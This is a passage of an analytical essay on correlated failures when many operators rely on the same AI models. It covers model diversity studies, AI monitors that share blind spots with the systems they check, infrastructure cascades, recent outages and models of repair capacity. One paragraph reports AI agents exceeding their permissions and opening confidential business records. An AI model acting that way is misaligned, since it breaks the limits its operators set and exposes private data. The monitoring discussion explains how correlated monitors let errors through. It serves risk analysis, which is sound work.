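A second model could make it much rarer for all ten operators to fail together. Suppose five of them switch to a model with its own common cause of failure, which also occurs on one day in 10,000. If the two causes are independent, all ten operators fail together about once in 270,000 years. But if one in ten of these common failures affects both models, all ten fail together about once in 270 years. The studies of different models suggest that this overlap isn't zero, but they don't measure it. Agreement on 60% of wrong answers does not mean a beta factor of 0.6.

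### Choosing and training models that fail differently

An operator who wants a backup would want to know in advance which models fail differently from its own. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. Two texts that follow similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They corrected for similarity that comes only from using the same characters in similar proportions, then checked whether the resulting measure of difference predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate sets of test questions.

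Models that differed more failed together modestly less often. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference and shared failure was −0.216, and it was negative on all ten sets. Excess shared failure was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing, so two models can sound different and still fail together. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of models chosen for their differences is more reliable, which an operator would need to know.

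Developers could also train models to fail differently. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. If a model errs because of random choices in its training, retraining it with different random choices can produce a model that gets the case right. But if the dataset lacks the relevant examples, every model trained on it is likely to fail in the same way, and only more data will help.

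If one case in 1,000 is of some unusual kind, a dataset of 1,000 random cases has about a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A developer needs about 7,000 cases to bring that chance below one in 1,000. The shared-fault example involves such a gap, because the odd run of values resembles nothing in the model's training data. If ten operators each retrained the model on the same data, their systems would probably still all fail on the same morning.

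### When the monitor resembles the system it watches

People can't check every decision that a widely used AI system makes, so organisations increasingly use another model as a monitor. Let *b* be the chance that the system makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the monitor misses such an error. Ghanem shows that the rate at which errors get through is the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when the monitor is weakest where the system errs most.

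Suppose one in ten power schedules is hard. On the hard schedules, the planning model errs 10% of the time and the monitor misses half of the errors. On the easy ones, neither makes mistakes. Averaged over all schedules, the model's error rate is one in 100 and the monitor's miss rate is one in 20, so someone who tested them separately would expect a bad schedule to get through one time in 2,000. The real rate is one in 200, because all the model's errors occur on the hard schedules, where the monitor misses half of them.

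Goel and colleagues found evidence of this kind of weakness. They had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

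Ghanem recommends monitoring AI models with fixed rules, conventional software tests and mathematical proofs. For the kinds of fault they cover, these checks don't share a model's blind spots. For example, a grid operator could require a person's approval whenever scheduled supply falls more than 20% below the same day last week. That rule would catch the fault in the shared-fault example, but it would also raise false alarms on public holidays. Ghanem also suggests that models that write, defend and test software will all fail together, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested across all three jobs.

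People can also be an independent check, as long as they form a view before they see the model's answer. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no detectable drift in forecasts towards the models' answers. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

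### From shared mistakes to simultaneous breakdowns

Models that give the same wrong answers on a test may still fail at different times in use. Researchers give every model the same question, but operators rarely face the same input on the same day. The software around the model also differs. One supermarket's system may limit how far an order can fall overnight, while another's passes on whatever the model produces. Firms also install and update models on different dates, so some may be running a version without the flaw.

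These differences can lower the beta factor a lot. Suppose all ten operators run identical copies, which would agree on every test question, but only one failure in 100 comes from an input that reaches all of them on the same day. They would then all fail together about once in 270 years. In the shared-fault example, the common feed of market and weather data makes the failures simultaneous. Without it, the copies would still share the flaw, but it would show up in different places at different times, and the first operators hit could warn the rest.

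Simultaneous failure is more likely when a company runs a model on its own servers, because a new version can bring a new fault to many customers on the same day. Operators that use quite different models may also depend on one cloud provider, so an outage there would stop all of them. The coding studies don't cover this kind of failure. Ron and colleagues note that they tested only for mistakes in the programs themselves, not for network outages or crashes in outside tools. Test scores can therefore underestimate the risk of joint failure as well as overestimate it.

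Estimating the beta factor for real operators would require dated records of their failures and of the model and data sources each operator was using at the time. None of these studies has such records.

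## How have large failures without an attacker ended so far?

When many AI systems share a flaw, the knock-on effects may do more damage than the first mistakes. In the shared-fault example, cold stores shut down because power stations are idle, and suppliers and engineers stay at home because payments are blocked. No AI failure on that scale has happened, so the best evidence about how one would end comes from power grids and ordinary software. People have recovered from large failures of both, usually within a day or a few days. To judge whether they would recover from a much larger one, we need to know how the recent failures spread and what allowed people to stop them.

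### How one failure becomes many

Suppose ten power lines each carry 85 units of power and can carry up to 100. If one fails, its load moves to the other nine, which then carry about 94 units each and keep working. If a second line fails before anyone repairs the first, the remaining eight would have to carry about 106 units each. Safety devices disconnect them, and all ten lines are out although only two were faulty. If each line had carried 60 units, the system could have lost four lines and kept working. That spare capacity costs money and seems wasteful when nothing fails.

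A cascade can also pass between different systems. A power station needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks of equal size, which we can think of as power stations and control computers. Each station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

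1. A random fault knocks out some of the power stations.
2. The computers that depended on those stations stop.
3. Their loss cuts other computers off from the main network, so those stop too.
4. The stations that relied on those computers stop and cut off more stations, and so on until nothing else fails.

In the model, each station has an average of *k* random links to other stations. A single network keeps a working core as long as more than 1/*k* of its stations survive, while two networks that depend on each other need about 2.46/*k*. With four links on average, a single network can lose almost 75% of its stations before the core disappears, but a coupled network can lose only about 39%.

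The coupled pair also collapses with less warning. In the model, when stations have four links on average, losing 20% of them leaves about 71% working, losing 35% leaves about 46%, and losing 39% leaves none. A single network that lost 39% of its stations would still have about 54% working. In simulations close to the tipping point, the working core stayed almost the same size through many steps of the cascade and then suddenly vanished.

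Backup power makes a large difference to how connected networks fail. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of its model in which some computers have emergency power and can run without their station. The collapse was still abrupt when 80% of each network depended on the other, but when only 10% did, the networks declined gradually, much as a single network would.

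Buldyrev and colleagues' model is probably too pessimistic about real grids. Korkali (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared it with three models that include the physics of electricity. In those three, closer links between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable in every case except the most extreme, where a communication failure immediately caused a grid failure. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that extreme case throughout. They illustrate their model with the Italian blackout of September 2003, but they connected each internet server to the nearest power station on a map, so their figure doesn't reconstruct the event. The actual blackout began when a tree knocked out a line from Switzerland, and it cut power to 56 million people, according to Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011).

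Engineers call restarting a grid from nothing a black start. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their own pumps and controls, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or diesel generators. Each of these powers a short stretch of line and a few customers, forming a small island. Operators add customers in steps, because supply and demand have to match from second to second and too large a step shuts the island down again. They then synchronise neighbouring islands, join them and use the larger grid to start the remaining stations. Operators need undamaged lines, staff who know the plan, and telephones and control equipment that still work during a blackout. A live grid across the border helps a great deal, because it can supply power straight away.

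### Six recent failures

On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to security software that many large organisations run on Windows computers. The update called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then.

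Withdrawing the update did not fix most of the crashed computers, because a computer that crashes while starting up can't easily download a correction. Technicians had to start many of the machines by hand and delete the faulty file. Flights were still disrupted four days later, according to AccuWeather's *We finally know what caused the global tech outage*. Similarly, if the publisher of a flawed open-weight model withdrew it, that would not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

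The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread much faster. A 49-member expert panel found no single cause in its final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Power flows were oscillating, voltage control had gaps, and generators in Spain cut their output or disconnected in quick succession. The loss of these generators raised the voltage further, which caused others to disconnect. Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

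Three hours later, Spain had eight black-start islands running and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe. Power Peak Digest reports that some early black-start attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting. But Portugal had restored its whole transmission grid by 00:22, and Spain by 04:00.

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet, had a fault in its domain name system, which tells computers where to find one another. Amazon traced it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left the address record for one of its databases empty. The servers behind that address were still there, but other systems couldn't find them. Engineers corrected the record by hand, but the fault had already set off others. The outage disrupted 142 AWS services and took about 15 hours to resolve fully, according to Cabral, in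 *The sneeze that gave half the internet flu*.

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 resembled the case of the ten power lines. Microsoft first attributed it to a network capacity upgrade. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) summarises the company's later incident report, which gives a fuller explanation. An update in July had introduced a defect into the gateway servers that connect users to services such as Outlook. The defect did no harm for more than three months, and Microsoft's tests missed it because they used older hardware and different traffic.

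On 12 November, an automated system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also handled email. About 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline. As North American use peaked, the defect made servers stop responding, and the software that normally redirects users to healthy servers overloaded those too. More than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate safeguard that should have contained the failure also didn't work.

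Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old. Its engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code, and each server needed two restarts to apply it. Servers sometimes failed again when they came back online and received the waiting traffic. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records. Microsoft extended the time its system keeps trying to deliver an email from 24 hours to 48, and found no business messages permanently lost.

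The next day, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment couldn't cope. Radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, so the FAA stopped departures across the country. Controllers used the radio and radar links that still worked to land about 3,500 aircraft already in the air. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking two sites from it, and departures resumed less than five hours after the trouble began, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

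Everyone involved wanted the planes flying again, but they still disagree about the cause. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA blamed a bad installation, while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary also accused L3Harris of failing to hand over network logs, which the company disputes.

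On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed transactions until about 6:30 p.m. Customers of other banks had trouble mainly with payments to or from Chase, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. Their own banks kept working, so the failure did not cascade.

### What the failures cost

The loss figures below measure different things. Parametrix, an insurance firm, made the CrowdStrike estimate, and Anderson Economic Group (AEG), an American consultancy, made those for Microsoft and the ground stop.

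| Failure | Immediate cause | Time to breakdown | Time to restoration | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 78 minutes | Several days | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Poor voltage control and generator disconnections | About 90 seconds | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | All 31,538 megawatts of demand |
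| AWS, October 2025 | Fault in internet address records | Minutes | About 15 hours | Disruption to 142 services |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant defect under unusual load | Under two hours | About 24 hours | About $7 billion worldwide (AEG) |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Router installation that overloaded the network | Same afternoon | Under five hours for departures, days for schedules | $1.9 billion (AEG) |
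| JPMorgan Chase, November 2026 | Software bug | Same morning | Same evening | Delayed payments |

AEG's figure for the ground stop counts only costs to passengers, such as lost time, hotels and meals (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). The brokerage Bernstein separately estimated that the four largest American airlines would lose about $345 million before tax. Estimates for the Microsoft outage vary much more. Kovrr, which models cyber risk, put the worldwide cost at about $16 billion, while its competitor CyberCube expected insurers to pay less than $100 million (Haber, *Microsoft ve ABD uçuş krizinin faturası ağırlaştı!*).

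The world economy produces more than $300 billion of goods and services a day, so even the Kovrr figure is about 5% of one day's output. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports AEG's estimate that the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada had a direct cost of nearly $10.7 billion in today's money. These events were serious for the people they affected, but none came close to testing whether a modern economy could survive.

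### Whether the November outages were connected

The Microsoft, FAA and Chase failures happened within five days, and Apple's cloud services failed the day after the Chase outage. Many people suspected an attack, but Microsoft, the FAA and Chase each said they had found no sign of a cyberattack. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was "zero evidence" of a connection, and the companies gave separate technical explanations, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*.

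Nikesh Arora, the head of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on 18 November that the week's events "are not a coincidence" and that AI was making it easy for hackers to attack many customers, as Goel reports in *Tech outages no coincidence, AI making cyberattacks easier*. He gave a milder account on an earnings call the same day, which World Journal's *Palo Alto執行長：系統接連中斷是2大因素平行發生導致* describes. He said that AI-assisted attacks were rising and that, at the same time, the number of serious software vulnerabilities had reached almost seven times last year's monthly average. IT staff were rushing to patch them, he said, and some of the outages were side effects of patches and updates.

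The milder account seems more plausible. Arora's post gave no evidence about any particular outage, and his company sells protection against the attacks he described. But rushed patching doesn't obviously explain the Microsoft outage, because the faulty code went out gradually in July and caused no trouble until November. If rushed patching caused some of the others, AI may have contributed by helping people find vulnerabilities, without any AI system failing. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, and nobody has shown that an AI failure caused any of the outages in the table. If an attacker turns out to have caused one, that outage would no longer be evidence about failures without an attacker.

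### What made recovery possible

The equipment survived in all of these cases. Iberian generators disconnected before the voltage could damage them, so operators could use them again that night. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed worked normally once someone removed the file. Hurricane Maria, by contrast, destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and crews needed about eleven months to reconnect the last customers, even with help from the mainland and no attacker working against them.

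Skilled people did the repairs. Spanish and Portuguese operators knew how to restore a grid by reconnecting separately powered sections, and Microsoft's engineers could write a new update when their normal tools were too slow. Automation could not have done all of this alone, and in the Microsoft outage it had helped spread the failure. These cases don't show whether people would keep such skills after years of relying on AI.

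It also helped that each failure left some systems working. France had only brief disturbances in a small area of the south-west, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, so Spain could draw on the French grid. CrowdStrike's update didn't affect Mac or Linux computers. During the Microsoft outage, British police forces could still answer the telephone when their email failed.

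Finally, the people making repairs usually had a working state to return to. CrowdStrike could delete a file, Microsoft could restore the code from before July, and L3Harris could block the sites that were flooding the network. Grid operators couldn't reinstall an earlier version of the grid, but they had a restoration plan and knew what normal operation looked like.

Recovery took longer where one of these conditions was weaker. Microsoft took much longer to restore its service than the FAA, partly because it had no quick way back to the older code. Organisations with many physical computers recovered more slowly from the CrowdStrike update than those whose machines ran in the cloud, according to Quartz's *The CrowdStrike tech outage cost the biggest companies more than $5 billion*, probably because someone had to visit each machine. Puerto Rico lost its equipment and needed most of a year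 to recover, even though it had skilled outside crews and an undamaged mainland.

### How far these cases support the sceptics

Sceptics can point to the great many smaller outages that companies and grid operators have recovered from. If people had recovered from 1,000 independent failures in a row, the chance of not recovering from the next similar one would probably be below about 0.3%. People also learn from each failure. Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones so that a fault in one can't spread so far, and the FAA has switched off the function behind the ground stop on more than 60 other routers. These recoveries and fixes are good evidence that society would recover from another failure of this size if no attacker were involved.

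This record is much weaker evidence about a larger failure, which could remove the conditions that made the recoveries possible. No event so far has combined destroyed equipment, skilled staff unable to work, no unaffected neighbours and no earlier version to return to, across many countries at once. A thousand more outages like Microsoft's would add almost no evidence about that case, because each would leave equipment intact and some neighbours unaffected.

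Past recoveries may not show how close a system came to collapse. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, the coupled networks keep nearly half their stations working after a loss of 35% and none after a loss of 39%. Operators who had only seen smaller losses would not have seen the tipping point. Real grids may not have such a sharp tipping point, if Korkali is right, but nobody has measured where the limit lies for power, payments, food and communications together. The record is also biased towards recoveries, because people write incident reports after they have fixed the problem, and a permanent, worldwide collapse might leave nobody to study it.

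Most of the conditions would hold at first in the shared-fault example. The power stations and warehouses would be undamaged, the engineers would still know their jobs, and countries that used a different model could help. But going back to an earlier version of the planning model might not help, because its mistake comes from a gap in its training data that older versions would probably share. Deleting CrowdStrike's faulty file worked because that mistake was new. Operators would then have to return to manual scheduling or much simpler software.

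If every country with a modern grid used the model and it failed, no country would have a neighbour with power to help restart its grid after a total blackout. That alone wouldn't make recovery impossible. Iceland's grid isn't connected to any other country's, so its operator has to be able to restart it alone. But grid operators have never had to do this everywhere at once while payments, fuel deliveries and food supplies were failing for the same reason. They would have to finish before their backup batteries and diesel ran out.

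## Can damage spread faster than people notice and correct it?

A loud fault, such as a blackout, stops something people use, so complaints arrive within minutes. The big outages of 2024 to 2026 were all loud once they began to do harm, which helped engineers fix them in hours or days. A silent fault leaves everything running but produces wrong results that look right, so it can do harm for years before anyone starts a repair.

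AI systems can fail silently too. In November 2026, Business Standard reported on incidents described by CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. During research and evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exceeded their permissions and opened business records containing personal and confidential information. The organisations that held the records found out only because the AI providers disclosed it. The publisher of an open-weight model couldn't have warned them, because it can't see what other people's copies are doing.

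### How a silent fault damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers sold from the 1930s for refrigerators and, later, spray cans. They don't catch fire or poison people, so they seemed unusually safe. But they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction and can destroy more ozone.

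Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing in spring. Earlier calculations had predicted much smaller losses. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's press release on the 1995 chemistry prize, negotiations on limiting CFCs had no real urgency until this finding. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which phases the gases out.

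In *The Ozone Hole* (2004), Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared a Nobel Prize, explains that nobody predicted the hole because five things have to coincide. Temperatures have to fall below about −80°C for ice particles to form and take up the nitrogen compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive. Two inactive chlorine compounds then have to react on the particles and release chlorine gas. Sunlight has to return after the polar winter and split the gas into atoms. The atoms have to start a chain reaction that destroys ozone. Finally, a stable ring of winds has to bring more reactive chlorine down from higher altitudes.

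The ozone loss also rises with the square of the concentration of chlorine monoxide, the compound that drives the chain reaction. When that concentration grew by 4% a year, the loss grew by 8%. Stratospheric chlorine had reached about six times its natural level, so Crutzen estimated that this kind of loss was 36 times as great as before CFCs.

Scientists identified the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole within about two years, partly through luck. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone in the same place since the 1950s, and a controversy over supersonic aircraft had already led chemists to study the ozone layer.

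Crutzen thought the outcome could easily have been much worse. In his chapter of *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), he writes that bromine is almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone than chlorine, atom for atom, and doesn't need ice particles to become active. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argues, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem. He had made the same point in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), concluding that mankind had been "extremely lucky" (quoted in Rockström, *Obituary for Paul J. Crutzen*, 2021).

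This is an expert's judgement about something that didn't happen, with no estimate of how many people would have died. Rockström writes that Crutzen told close colleagues how near humanity had come to a disastrous and irreversible outcome. In his published account, Crutzen calls the alternative catastrophic but doesn't call it irreversible. Bromine gases also leave the atmosphere eventually, so any permanent loss would have depended on what happened to people and crops in the meantime. Crutzen expected ozone to recover from CFCs over about a century, and Rockström reports that ozone over Antarctica is already recovering significantly.

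People noticed and corrected this fault, as the sceptics would expect, but they had time to do so because industry happened to choose the less destructive element. That choice did not depend on whether anyone intended harm.

### When the people responsible resist correction

Some people knew for years about a silent fault in the British Post Office's accounting software, but the organisation kept denying it. The Post Office began installing the software, called Horizon and supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Bugs made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

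Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that some employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon Online, a later version, sometimes showed gains and losses that didn't exist. Yet the Post Office kept insisting that the system was accurate. It could compare the accounts of all branches, while a subpostmaster could see only one branch's. But it had a growing reason not to look closely, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction based on its data.

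In 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that the campaign for justice sped up greatly after ITV broadcast a drama about it. By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Lloyd also describes Capture, an older program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. Consultants did not conclude until 2024 that it too was probably faulty.

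Nobody wanted the Horizon software to fail, yet repair met resistance for about two decades. This contradicts the first claim in the sceptics' reply, that nothing works against repair when systems fail by accident.

Horizon's damage grew at a roughly steady rate, however. Courts convicted about 60 people a year, and a fault in one branch couldn't spread to another. With a fault of that kind, waiting twice as long does roughly twice the harm. Delay does much more harm if the damage causes further damage.

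### A simple model of growth and correction

Suppose that each faulty system causes an average of *g* others to fail per day, and that repair crews can fix a constant number, *c*, per day. If *D* systems are faulty, that number changes by *gD* − *c* per day, so damage shrinks only while *D* is below *c*/*g*.

For example, suppose ten systems are faulty, the number doubles every day without repairs, and crews can repair 1,000 systems a day. Daily doubling corresponds to a continuous growth rate of *g* = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, so the threshold is 1,000/0.69, or about 1,440 systems. Without repairs, the number of faulty systems reaches 1,280 after seven days and crosses the threshold about four hours later.

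If crews start work after exactly seven days, they clear all the faulty systems in just over three days. If they start one day later, they face 2,560 faulty systems and never catch up. A week into the repairs there are about 144,000, even though the crews have repaired 1,000 a day.

The table shows how long people would have to start repairs under different assumptions, always beginning with ten faulty systems.

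| Time for damage to double | Repairs a day | Threshold (systems) | Time until damage crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1,440 | 7 days |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 2,890 | 8 days |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 14,430 | 10.5 days |
| 2 days | 1,000 | 2,890 | 16 days |
| 1 week | 1,000 | 10,100 | 70 days |

Doubling the number of repair crews gives people only one more day to notice the fault, while halving the growth rate gives them nine more. If this is roughly right, spare capacity and barriers between systems help more than a larger emergency team, because they slow a cascade.

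The model leaves out several things, some of which support the sceptics. Growth has to stop when no vulnerable systems remain, and it slows well before that. A standard way to include this is to assume that the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of systems that have already failed. Under this assumption, if there are *N* vulnerable systems, the number of faulty ones can never grow by more than *gN*/4 a day, even without repairs. With daily doubling and 1,000 repairs a day, the crews eventually repair every faulty system, however late they start, as long as there are fewer than about 5,800 vulnerable systems.

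With 100,000 vulnerable systems, damage could spread faster than crews could repair it. But it could affect no more than those 100,000 systems, and if repaired systems stayed repaired, the crews could finish in about 100 days. People could manage that long with a broken booking system, but not with a broken food supply.

Repair capacity can also grow. Governments can bring in engineers from elsewhere, and engineers can automate a fix so that the number of repairs each day rises with the number of faulty systems. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes correct a fault for millions of users with one update. If repairs fix a constant share of the faulty systems each day, and that share is larger than the daily rate at which faults spread, the number of faulty systems falls, however large it has become.

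Capacity can also shrink. In the shared-fault example, some engineers can't buy fuel to get to work, and if half the crews stay at home, the threshold in the first row of the table falls to about 720. Every copy of the model also fails on the same morning, before the cascade adds more damage, so damage might start above the threshold, leaving the crews no chance to act early.

### How fast real failures move

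Some of the fastest examples come from financial markets. The best known is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the two US market regulators described in a joint report. A fund manager used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

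At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and shares regained most of their sudden losses within about 20 minutes. People could hardly have worked out what was happening that quickly, but they had installed the safeguard beforehand.

A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, which US prosecutors said had contributed to the flash crash. Still, much of the crash's speed came from programs reacting to one another.

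No safeguard stopped a software error in time at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent out many unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old code run there too.

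Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute, and needed investors to rescue it within days. Its first attempt to correct the problem made the damage grow faster, which the model doesn't account for.

Both failures ended on the day they began, and the rest of the economy carried on. Markets are also unusual in that they can reverse some damage, whereas a missed insulin delivery can't be undone. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

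### Patching software, and shocks that keep coming

Organisations fix flaws in ordinary software far more slowly. The best recent figures come from the 2026 edition of an annual study of security incidents by Verizon, an American telecoms company, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time for full patching was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, SecurityWeek reports. Organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch.

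Together, these figures suggest that the amount of patching hardly changed. For every 100 listed flaws that an organisation faced in the first year, it faced about 150 in the second. It patched 38 in the first year and 39 in the second, so the number left unpatched rose from 62 to 111. This arithmetic is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but the result closely resembles the fixed repair capacity in the model. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes Verizon's explanation that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them".

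Attackers have become much faster over the same period. Google's researchers found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack using the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and they estimate −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks begin before a patch exists, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* says now happens routinely. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

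Those averages leave out flaws that attackers never use, and an accidental fault has no attacker trying to exploit it before it is patched. So they don't show how fast an accident would spread. The patching times are more relevant, because an organisation that takes six weeks to install a security patch might take about as long to replace a faulty AI model, unless the fault is obvious enough to make replacement urgent. Even then, some operators can't act quickly. Business Standard notes that railways and energy companies can't simply turn off their systems to install updates.

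People now notice intrusions much sooner than they did a decade ago, even though intruders try to hide. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, slightly longer than in 2024 but far below the 146 days of 2015, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant reported by SecurityWeek. Victims discovered the breach themselves in 52% of cases. But fast-growing damage could still spread widely in 14 days. If the number of faulty systems doubled daily, ten would become about 164,000 in that time.

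Shocks can also arrive faster than people recover from them. Suppose a serious failure occurs every month and one team needs six weeks to recover from each. That creates 72 weeks of work a year, so the team falls 20 weeks further behind each year, even though it could handle any single failure. Several teams working in parallel could keep up, but society would still always be recovering from at least one failure, and would meet the next with depleted stocks and tired staff.

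Even a team that is fast enough on average can fall behind for a while. If recovery takes three weeks and failures happen at random, one a month on average, the next failure has about a 50% chance of happening before the team has recovered from the last.

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of software flaws are arriving faster than people can deal with them, and that the backlog has already forced some programmes that accept such reports to close, including those of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty. Closing a programme removes its backlog, but some of the flaws that people would have reported may now remain in the software. A society facing repeated AI failures might similarly cope by choosing to leave some of them unrepaired.

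### Failures that stop themselves

A self-reinforcing failure can continue without an adversary. The shared-fault example could easily contain a loop like the one in the flash crash. The planning model cuts orders because it estimates that demand has collapsed. Shops then have less to sell, so the next day's data show lower sales, and every copy cuts orders again. If each round cut orders by 10% and took a day, orders would be down by more than half after a week, even if the data contained no further odd values.

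But this loop continues only while the copies are running, and they need electricity, networks and working computers. If the copies leave enough power stations idle, the machines they run on lose power and the faulty orders stop. This is a strong point for the sceptics, because an AI failure that destroys the infrastructure it depends on limits itself, whereas a self-spreading pathogen needs only people to infect.

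How much this limits the damage depends on the failure. Many data centres have diesel generators, so some copies would keep running after nearby homes lost power, and copies in countries that still had power would not stop at all. A failure that does not disrupt the system's own power supply can go on for years, as Horizon's did. A planning model that made food a little scarcer each month could also run that long.

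Harm may also continue after its cause stops. Chlorine from old CFCs goes on destroying ozone for decades after factories stop making them. A blackout ends the faulty orders, but operators must still restart the grid, and food spoils in cold storage.

After a blackout, operators would have a chance to leave the faulty software off when they restored power, but only if they knew which software had caused it. Otherwise, its copies would restart with everything else, read data that now showed a real slump, and make the same mistake. To prevent that, operators would have to find the cause before restoring full power, while many of the records they needed were on computers that were still off.

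## Does mass misuse lack an adversary?

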